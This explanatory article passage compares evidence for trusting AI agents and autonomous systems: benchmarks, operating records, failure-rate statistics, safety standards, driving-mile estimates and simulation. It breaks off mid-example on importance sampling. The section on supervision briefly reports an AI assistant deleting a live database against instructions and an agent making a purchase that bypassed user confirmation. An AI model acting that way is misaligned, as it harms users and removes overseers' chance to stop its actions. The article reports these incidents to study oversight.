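# Trust in AI agent outputs: how test history, simulation and operating records compare with benchmark scores

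## What developers rely on when they trust an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. The people who build or buy one need evidence that it will work, and the available evidence varies a lot between fields. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. A software company choosing an AI system to write code usually has much less evidence. Often its main figure is the system's score on a few hundred programming tasks, which the system attempted in a test environment and a program graded as pass or fail.

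A system builds its operating record by doing the job, whereas its benchmark score comes from a test. Benchmarks are useful because they are cheap to run, developers can repeat them on every new version, and rival systems can take the same one. Problems arise when buyers treat a benchmark score as if it were an operating record.

### Agents, benchmarks and records of use

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools, for example to edit files or run programs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats an agent as an AI model together with its harness, the software that processes inputs, manages the model's use of tools and returns results. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in reliability, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. Mistakes can also compound, because each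 step builds on earlier ones. An agent that misreads a file early on may write code for the wrong problem over the next twenty steps.

An engineering agent is an AI agent that does software, hardware or mechanical engineering work. In software, it often delivers that work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project. A maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, then accepts ("merges") or rejects the pull request.

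A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic or agreed way of scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from problem reports in popular Python projects. A solution succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

A simulated run is one trial of a system in an artificial environment that imitates its real one. The environment might be a virtual street, or a mock airline help desk where a second AI model plays the customer. Some benchmarks consist entirely of simulated runs, but developers tend to use benchmarks to compare results on fixed tasks, and simulation to vary the conditions and produce rare or dangerous ones on demand.

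An operating record is a count of a system's successes and failures in real use, together with the amount of use. The amount of use is easy to leave out, but a firm that can describe its agent's five worst mistakes without knowing how many tasks the agent attempted has only a list of incidents and cannot calculate a failure rate.

### Failure rates and usage profiles

The failure rate is the probability of failure per task, or the expected number of failures per hour or mile. The right unit depends on the job. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, give two examples from safety engineering. Flight-control software in an airliner works continuously, and engineers usually translate its requirement into a one-in-a-billion probability of catastrophic failure per hour. A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when the reactor enters a potentially dangerous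 state, so its requirement is per demand, and for some reactors it is one failure in 10,000 demands. Which requirement is stricter in practice depends on how often the demands arise. AI agents mostly work in tasks, so a rate per task is the natural choice.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that a conventional program has a probability of failure because nobody knows all of its faults or which inputs will come next, even though it either always fails or never fails when given exactly the same input in the same state. AI agents add another source of uncertainty, because the same agent can take different steps on a second attempt at the same task and get a different result.

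A system's failure rate depends on what the system has to deal with, so it holds only for a particular usage profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. Reliability engineers usually call this an "operational profile". Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, used the term for a numerical description of how people will use a system, which developers can use to guide their testing. In slides on the method, Musa (1999) gave the example of a telephone system in which answered voice calls without a pager made up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, fax calls 15% and other operations the rest.

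An agent's failure rate can depend heavily on its mix of tasks. Suppose a coding agent fails on 2% of small bug fixes and 30% of database changes. It would fail on 4.8% of tasks in a project with nine bug fixes for every database change, but on 16% in a project with equal numbers of each. A benchmark score measures the agent's performance on the mix of tasks the benchmark's makers chose.

### Trust in a system and trust in one output

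People use "trust" for two beliefs that need different evidence. A good history supports trust in a system, which is the belief that it will probably do well next time. Trusting a particular output means believing that it is correct, and people need to examine the output itself to justify that belief.

If an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, a sensible estimate before anyone looks at its latest code is that the code has a 90% chance of being correct. If the project's tests pass every correct change and catch eight out of ten faulty ones, then of 100 changes, the 90 correct ones pass and so do two of the ten faulty ones. A change that passes is therefore correct in 90 cases out of 92, or about 98%. Passing the tests raises confidence in that change but doesn't make the agent more reliable, so the estimate for its next change, before testing, is still 90%. Even an excellent change that passes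 every check is only one success, which is weak evidence about the next change.

An agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for checking the result. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes by telling the customer the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

Engineering agents have an advantage over driverless cars because developers can review an agent's pull request before merging it. A passenger has to trust the car because nobody can review a braking decision before the car acts on it. A limited operating record is therefore more acceptable for an engineering agent, provided someone actually examines its work.

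### Supervised and unsupervised use

In supervised use, a person can correct or reject a system's action before it takes effect. Unsupervised systems act without a person's approval, so a failure rate that is acceptable under supervision can be ruinous without it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent with a 90% success rate whose failures nobody can predict. Such an agent could be good enough to assist a person, they write, but not to work on its own.

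As a hypothetical but plausible example, suppose a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person an hour. An agent attempts all of them and fails at ten. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each result, catches nine of the failures and redoes those tasks by hand. This takes about 26 hours of human time instead of 100, and one faulty change gets through. Without the reviewer, the work takes no human time at first, but all ten faulty changes go into effect and nobody knows which ones they are. The team may not care if they are clumsy labels on an internal web page, but it will if they are refunds to customers. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that the consequences of a failure should determine how much reliability to demand. A reviewer reduces the harm by catching most failures before they take effect.

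Whether an agent's failures are predictable matters as much as its 90% success rate. If all the failures fall on database changes, which make up a tenth of the work, the team can give those changes to a person and let the agent handle the rest alone. The team would have to check everything done by an agent whose failures are scattered over every kind of task. Both agents score 90%, so they can't be distinguished by accuracy alone, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

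Supervision works only if a person can stop an agent's action before it takes effect. Among the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation. A written instruction doesn't give a person the chance to stop an action, and neither does a confirmation step that the agent can bypass. A single agent can also be supervised for some actions and not others. For example, its pull request waits for a maintainer, while the commands it ran along the way took effect immediately.

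Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding to reduce it. Littlewood and Strigini describe air traffic control software that was long regarded as not safety-critical because controllers could fall back on manual methods if it failed. Growing traffic was eroding that fallback. Something similar could plausibly happen to a maintainer whose agents produce more pull requests than one person can read carefully. The maintainer would still approve the pull requests but do little checking.

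This also affects the interpretation of operating records. In the example above, one faulty change in 100 reached the product, but that 1% is the combined failure rate of the agent and the reviewer. Developers who mistake it for the agent's own failure rate and remove the reviewer should expect ten faulty changes in 100 to reach the product.

### Four questions to ask of any evidence

Aviation regulators met a version of this problem when manufacturers wanted credit for software that had already been running somewhere else. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, sort the issues under problem reporting, operation, environment and time. With a little rearrangement, their scheme gives four questions that apply to test results and simulated runs as well as to operating records:

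1. How many trials were there?
2. How closely did the trials resemble real use?
3. Has the system changed since?
4. Would anyone have noticed a failure?

A small sample can make an agent look more reliable than it is. An agent that fails on one task in ten still has about a 35% chance of completing ten tasks without a failure. The unit of measurement also matters. Ferrell and Ferrell mention a software function that runs only during landing, for which total flight hours would badly overstate the experience. Similarly, six months of service provide little evidence of how an agent handles database changes if it made only three of them.

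A large total of operating experience can shrink to almost nothing when only use in similar conditions is counted. In an example from the handbook, 10,000 copies of a program are in use, but only ten of them in conditions like the proposed ones. The handbook also describes how the Ariane 5 rocket reused software from Ariane 4, including an alignment function that served a launch sequence no longer in use. An error in that function set off a chain of events that ended with the rocket destroying itself. Another of the handbook's examples is the Patriot missile system, which met its specification, but the specification was written for hours of operation against hostile aircraft. At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, its operators used it against missiles and left it running for days. Its clock drifted, and it failed to intercept a Scud. Even small differences in conditions can cause failure, because digital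 systems do not degrade smoothly. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but according to Littlewood and Strigini, we usually can't infer that software that works in one context will work in another, even a similar one.

The case for trusting an AI agent looks weakest when the agent changes. Ferrell and Ferrell warn that when some users install a correction and others do not, the operating history can no longer be treated as a whole. An assessor has to divide it by version and count only the versions clearly similar to the one intended for use. An agent changes whenever its developer replaces the model or alters the harness, which may happen several times a year. Rerunning old tasks helps, and Anthropic recommends keeping a standing set that the agent should pass almost every time, so that a falling score reveals a fault. A steady score is reassuring about those tasks, but it does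 not make the previous version's operating record apply to the new one.

Whether anyone notices a failure depends partly on the kind of failure. A car crash is hard to miss, and American rules require driverless car operators to report even contact that causes minor damage. Human drivers leave far more crashes unreported. Waymo cites a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Software failures can be much harder to notice. Users find a way around a problem and stop reporting it, as Ferrell and Ferrell observe, and some vendors do not ask for reports of repeat occurrences. A bug in a merged pull request may go undiscovered for months, and until someone finds it, the pull request counts as a success in the agent's record.

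A strong answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, running a million trials does not make up for running them in the wrong conditions. Industrial safety standards are similarly strict. According to the *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023), a user who wants to call equipment "proven in use" needs a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, a record of hours in use, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and evidence of how the manufacturer controls quality and versions.

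*Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) contains decision diagrams for assessing the service history of aircraft equipment one question at a time. Most paths through the diagrams end with the assessor discarding the history.

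## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

### Tests without a failure

A short calculation gives the number of failure-free tasks needed to make luck an unlikely explanation. If an agent fails each task with probability p, and one task has no bearing on the next, it succeeds on a single task with probability 1 − p and on n tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject an explanation under which the observed result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. A failure-free test is therefore just long enough to reject a failure probability of p when

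(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so n is about 3/p.

For n tasks without a failure, the same rule gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This is the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at the 5% level. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n, according to the guidance for safety engineers in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

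An agent that completes 500 tasks without a failure therefore has an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate. A team that delegates 1,000 tasks a week to the agent can't rule out an average of six failures a week. It would need 3,000 failure-free tasks to rule out an average of more than one a week, and 156,000, or three years of the agent's work, to rule out more than one a year. The same ratio holds for any period, so a team that wants to claim at most one failure a month needs three months of work without any.

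Here, "95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.6% would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean result. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.6%. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how reliable the agent was likely to be before the test.

The test is also hard to pass. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 0.6% has only a 5% chance of completing 500 tasks without a failure. Even at 0.1%, a sixth of the claimed rate, an agent has a 39% chance of failing at least once. Testing can continue after a failure, but one failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the method for calculating these multipliers from the chi-squared distribution. With one failure in 500 tasks, the bound is about 0.95%, and the agent would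 need to reach about 790 tasks in total without another failure to bring it back to 0.6%.

### One failure in a billion hours

The 3/p rule is practical for a target of one failure in 100 tasks but unworkable for aviation's targets. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best known of these, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Such a strict target is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Those odds imply about 100 million flying hours for the whole fleet. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating the target would take three billion failure-free hours, or the working lives of 30 such fleets.

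Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask what a clean record implies about the future, and for this they used Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian assessor starts with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises it as results come in. Suppose the system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The chance of running t₀ hours without a failure is then e^(−λt₀), so a clean run counts heavily against high rates and hardly at all against low ones. To represent an assessor who knows almost nothing, they used a prior that gives every rate the same weight. Averaging over all the rates, each weighted by how well it fits the clean run, gives the chance of another t hours without a failure:

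t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When the future period t is as long as the failure-free period already observed, t₀, the chance of getting through it without a failure is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 9% chance of another 10,000. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

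Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since an assessor usually knows something about how engineers built the system. So they also worked backwards from an assessor who sees 1,000 failure-free hours and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting another million, to find what that assessor must have believed before the test. In one of their solutions, the assessor already gave the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. In another, the figure was 49.9%. Nearly all of the assessor's final confidence therefore came from earlier beliefs rather than from the 1,000 hours of testing.

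Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total test time needed to reach the estimate rose from 22 times that mean to 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and once developers have removed them, only the rare ones remain. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

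Under this argument, the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. Readers have sometimes taken the limit to be fixed, for example at one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests affordable, but then other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that judges the results is right. Testing AI agents raises the same doubts. A developer may be able to afford 100,000 automatically graded coding tasks, but a grader that misses a type of bug on one task will probably miss it on all of them.

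### Failure-free hours in a safety standard

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. An annex to the standard applies the 3/p rule to software that already has an operating history. The table takes its failure rates from *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* and the annex's requirements at 95% confidence from *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), which reproduces them. The last column converts the hours into calendar time for 10,000 copies running day and night.

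| Level | Hours per dangerous failure | Failure-free hours needed | Failure-free demands needed, if the function acts on demand | Time for 10,000 copies to run the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 to 1 million | 3 million | 300 | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 1 million to 10 million | 30 million | 3,000 | 125 days |
| SIL 3 | 10 million to 100 million | 300 million | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion | 3 billion | 300,000 | 34 years |

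On arithmetic alone, an agent that completed 500 tasks without a failure would have enough successes for SIL 1 and a sixth of the number needed for SIL 2.

The required hours depend a good deal on convention. The annex uses the strict end of each band, so a SIL 2 system has to show a rate of one failure in ten million hours. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the lenient end and arrives at a tenth of the hours. Analog Devices suggests using the stricter end because a component is usually only one part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the function's allowance for failure. The car standard, ISO 26262, requires only 70% confidence, which cuts 30 million hours to 12 million. A claim that a product has "enough hours for SIL 2" can be judged only if the supplier states which failure rate and confidence level it used.

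Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, has no such table. According to Daniels and Tudor, it gives no guidance on predicting software reliability because its writers did not trust the results of the available methods. Littlewood and Strigini had already criticised this approach in an earlier version of the standard. They objected that regulators needed a very low probability of failure but certified software on evidence of good engineering practice, which can't show that the software achieves it.

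### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to cars. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the formula for a failure-free test requires 275 million miles without a death before a developer can claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

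Kalra and Paddock treat this as a minimum, because real cars will eventually be involved in deaths. A developer may then want to estimate the actual rate from the number of failures. The standard deviation of a count of x failures is about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. To get the margin down to 20%, the developer has to observe 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate.

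Showing an improvement is harder still. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ the car's lower one, the distance needed is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of declaring an improvement that does not exist to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, known as its "power". Testing a car that is 20% safer than human drivers requires about 11 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion miles, but also reduces the chance of detecting the difference to 50%. A car that is 5% safer requires 215 billion miles, because halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the driving needed.

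| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show the car is no worse, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement, at 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

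The columns for injuries and crashes are more encouraging, since a large test fleet can drive a few million miles. Even these figures assume that the human rate is fixed and known. Kalra and Paddock note that injuries and crashes often go unreported and that the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

The same formulas give much smaller numbers for AI agents, because their failures are far more common than road deaths. To estimate a 2% failure rate to within a fifth of its value, a team needs to observe 96 failures, which takes about 4,800 tasks. If the team already knows that its current agent fails on 5% of tasks and hopes that a new one fails on 4%, it needs about 2,500 tasks to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. That number is manageable if a program can grade the work, but it is a lot for a person to grade.

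A 100-car fleet would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, a figure that the software researcher Derek Jones called "just silly" in a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before anyone allows mass use. That seems right, since the evidence is supposed to justify putting 100,000 cars on public roads in the first place. Commercial service can produce large mileages, and Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million in the table, but the public takes the risk while those miles are being driven.

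### Adding what was known beforehand

A calculation based on mileage alone ignores how carefully a car was engineered. Strigini and his colleagues thought this unrealistic, because developers take many precautions before they let a car onto the road. Their alternative is a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies to the same driving problem.

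Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can really justify a prior in that much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

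Zhao and colleagues set an engineering goal ε of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Before road testing begins, the assessor has a prior confidence θ, say 90%, that the car meets this goal. They also assume a floor, a death rate that no car could beat, because even perfect software can't prevent every burst tyre. The claim to be proved is that the car's death rate p is no higher than the human one, which is much weaker than the goal.

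For a record without deaths, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate. A car just above the human rate breaks the claim by the smallest possible margin, so driving is least likely to expose it. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. The ratio is 2.1, so 69 million miles without a death are enough, which is a quarter of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

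With a prior confidence of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to rise 171-fold. This takes 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With a prior confidence of 50%, the formula gives 273 million, nearly the same as theirs. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles at all. The required distance can therefore be anything from zero to hundreds of millions of miles, depending on the prior confidence, which the assessor has to justify before testing starts.

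Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of driving can support a claim better than the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better. Deaths on the road are especially damaging to a strong prior. To claim a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, the conservative method requires about 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence, compared with about 5 billion by the classical method. The worst case puts all of that 90% confidence right at the floor, where 43 deaths would be practically impossible, so it takes an enormous distance to restore confidence in the claim.

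Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come from simple safety subsystems that do not rely on machine learning, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. An assessor could also look at the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor who starts out ignorant and sees a development method succeed n times out of n should expect the next success with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes out of eight to reach 90%. Each of those eight products must also have operated long enough to show that it was a success, which again raises the question of how much operation is enough.

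The same method works for an agent, with tasks in place of miles. Suppose a team wants to claim a failure rate of at most 0.6% and is already 90% confident that the agent meets a goal ten times stricter. The team then needs about 138 failure-free tasks instead of 500. If it is only 10% confident, it needs about 950. Starting with 90% confidence is hard to justify for a new general-purpose model across all kinds of engineering work. It is easier to justify for a narrow claim backed by a simple safeguard. If a small, well-tested filter blocks every command that deletes data, a team can reasonably start out confident that the agent will not delete the database.

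In recent work on the method, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. Many users care more about that probability than about a bound on a failure rate. But Strigini still writes that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence an assessor can have beforehand.

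### Trials that are not independent

All the figures so far assume that trials are independent, use stays the same, someone notices every failure and the system does not change. Daniels and Tudor think these assumptions are so rarely true of software that the calculations do more harm than good. Strigini agrees that assuming an unchanging system and environment is normally wrong, but still finds it useful as a best case. If a developer's evidence is insufficient even under ideal conditions, it is also insufficient under real ones. The calculation is therefore worth doing, but a passing result does not prove that the system is reliable.

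Software has memory, so the next trial can be very different from the last. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that can't go above 65,535. It works correctly 65,535 times, enough for the 3/p rule to give an upper bound of about one failure in 22,000 runs, and then fails on the next run. In another of their examples, a program that can't handle 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. It runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

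Ladkin accepts the difficulty but argues that some systems avoid it. Certain nuclear protection systems return to the same initial state after every demand, so earlier demands can't affect later ones. Ladkin and Littlewood give a contrasting example from general-purpose software, in which a client has 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. A single trial would have to be a whole session from start-up to shutdown, with all of its inputs and their timing, and probably no two sessions were the same. They conclude that accumulating hours of operation is generally not enough.

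A coding agent that starts each task with a fresh copy of the project and no memory of earlier work is like the nuclear system in this respect, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks or builds on its own earlier code has the counter problem.

Tasks can also be too similar. Suppose the 500 tasks are really 50 groups of ten near-copies, and the agent either succeeds on all ten in a group or fails on all ten. The team then has only 50 independent trials, so the upper bound is 6% instead of 0.6%, and the team with 1,000 tasks a week can't rule out 60 failures a week.

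Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, used software that classifies driving situations to study what happens when an assessor merely doubts that the trials are independent. As failure-free results build up, worst-case confidence first rises, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. This happens because conditions can stay easy for a long time, so a very long clean run is increasingly likely to reflect an easy period in which even unreliable software would not have failed.

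### Changed use and unnoticed failures

The 3/p rule also assumes that future tasks will come in the same mix as the tested ones. Ladkin insists that the mix should be identical, because even a small difference can cause failures that didn't appear in testing. He gives the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating history doesn't include that combination, because maintainers don't count maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will occasionally fail, however long it ran without failure before. He also describes software whose developers were sure that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

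The effect of a changed task mix is easy to estimate for an agent. Suppose 50 of the 500 failure-free tasks were database changes and the rest were small bug fixes. The upper bound on the failure rate for database changes alone is 3/50, or 6%. If database changes grow from a tenth of the work to half, the bound for the whole mix rises from 0.6% to about 3%, or up to 30 failures in a week of 1,000 tasks, even though the agent is the same.

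Unnoticed failures weaken the claim, because halving the share of failures that a team's checks catch doubles the upper bound on the agent's failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood require that every failure be recorded and that there be no false reports. If the checks catch only half of the agent's failures, 500 tasks without a detected failure give an upper bound of 1.2%. If they catch one in ten, the bound is 6%. Few teams know what share of failures their checks catch, so most can't make this correction precisely.

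A record can also omit the type of failure. Safety software in a car can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, but some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad compared assessments with and without this detail. It made no difference when there had been no failures, but it could make a large difference after a single one. In one case, about 900 billion correct classifications came before the failure, and restoring the earlier confidence took another 10 trillion. An analysis that ignored the type of failure gave a figure roughly a thousand times smaller. If the assessor's prior allowed that one type of error might be impossible, no finite number of correct classifications was enough. An agent's log has the same weakness if it uses one label for both tasks the agent gave up on and tasks where it delivered wrong code.

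### What a model update does to the claim

An update casts doubt on earlier test results even if it fixes a known failure. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out is to run the program for a long time after the fix. Ferrell and Ferrell would still count tests of clearly similar versions, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts only tests of the same version. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless the developer can justify keeping the old data.

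Take the agent with 500 failure-free tasks again, and suppose its supplier replaced the underlying model partway through. If the old trials no longer count, the claim depends on how many tasks the agent has completed since then:

| Failure-free tasks since the update | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Possible failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
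| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 0 | none | any number |

The new model may well be better than the old one, but the table shows only what the team can demonstrate. Immediately after an update, the team can't yet demonstrate anything about the new model's reliability.

Some methods carry part of the old evidence across an update, but they require high confidence that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver, and then gets new software. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice what the original needed.

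The car with a good predecessor needs more testing than the car with none, again because of the prior. The assessor was 90% confident that the original version was 100 times safer than a human driver. For the new version, the assessor has replaced that belief with a weaker one, an 80% confidence that it is no worse than the original. A team that thinks its agent's new model is "probably at least as good" is in much the same position.

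Frequent updates also limit the reliability a team can claim from testing a single version. If the supplier changes the model every eight weeks, a team that delegates 1,000 tasks a week can collect at most 8,000 results per version. If the team checks every result and finds no failures, its upper bound on the failure rate by the next update is 3/8,000, or about one failure in 2,700 tasks. It then has to start counting again from zero for the new version.

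## What simulated runs can show

Simulation removes one obstacle to these calculations, the time it takes to collect trials. A team can run a new version of an agent through millions of simulated trials before the next update. But the results are only as good as the match between the simulated environment and the real one. To turn the results into a failure rate, the team also has to know how often each situation comes up in real use.

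### How a driving simulator tests a car

In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, an AI model that generates simulated driving scenes. By then the company's software had driven nearly 200 million road miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation.

The simplest simulated test is a replay. Engineers take the sensor data from a real event, such as another car cutting across three lanes of a freeway, and feed it to a new version of the driving software to see what it would have done. This is called open-loop simulation, and its weakness is that the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the software does. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the car behind may drive straight through the simulated vehicle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* compares the method to stepping into a video replay.

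In closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to the car. The simulator calculates what the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) would detect. The driving software chooses how to steer and brake, the simulator moves the car and the surrounding traffic responds, and the cycle repeats. A scoring program then checks for collisions, broken traffic laws and uncomfortable driving. Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic for this. Reacting traffic is more realistic, but it adds the assumption that the simulator's model of how people drive is accurate.

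Once the simulated traffic reacts, engineers can vary the scene by making the other car cut in faster, adding a pedestrian, or changing a dry afternoon to a rainy night. With the World Model, they can do this by editing the road layout or typing an instruction. They can also change what the Waymo car does, for example to find out whether it could safely have kept going instead of giving way. Running a hundred variants of one near miss helps to show whether the software avoided a collision by a comfortable margin or by luck.

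The World Model can also generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to produce interactive 3D environments. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road, with camera images and matching lidar data. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into simulations, which Waymo says are the most realistic because they start from real events.

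The less a simulated scene resembles any recording, the less real data there is to check it against. If no Waymo car has encountered a tornado, nobody can compare the simulated lidar data with real lidar data. The announcement gives many striking examples but no figures for how closely simulated drives match real ones.

### Why simulated miles and road miles do not add up

The 3/n rule does not work on a total that adds ten billion simulated miles to Waymo's 271.3 million road miles. The rule requires trials in the same mix as real use, but engineers choose simulated miles because they are difficult. Engineers also run the same few seconds of driving repeatedly with small changes, so many of the trials are near-copies.

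Suppose a car meets a vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane once in ten million road miles. A fleet would have to drive about ten billion miles to meet this event 1,000 times, but a simulator can produce it 1,000 times on demand. Suppose the car collides in 20 of the runs, or 2%. The event then adds this much to the car's collision rate:

(1 / 10,000,000) × 0.02 = 2 collisions per billion miles

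That is one collision per 500 million miles. If each run covers a mile, someone who only counted miles would find 20 collisions in 1,000 miles and conclude that the car is very dangerous.

Counting miles can also undervalue a simulation. If the car had completed all 1,000 runs without a collision, they would have added only 1,000 miles to the total, but the upper bound on its collision rate with wrong-way vehicles would be 3/1,000, or 0.3% per encounter. If the simulator is accurate, the runs would provide as much evidence about how the car handles wrong-way vehicles as could be expected from ten billion miles of road driving, but no evidence about how it handles cyclists.

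### Weighting the runs by their real frequency

Importance sampling applies the same correction to many situations at once. Testers deliberately produce dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur, then give each run a weight that undoes the exaggeration:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × F(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs and xᵢ is the scenario in run i. F is 1 if the system failed in that run and 0 if it did not. p is the probability of the scenario in real use, and q is the probability that the simulator picks it. A scenario that the simulator picks five times as often as it occurs in real use gets a weight of one fifth.

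Suppose half of the 1,000 wrong-way runs and 18 of the 20 collisions took place in rain, although only a tenth of real encounters do.

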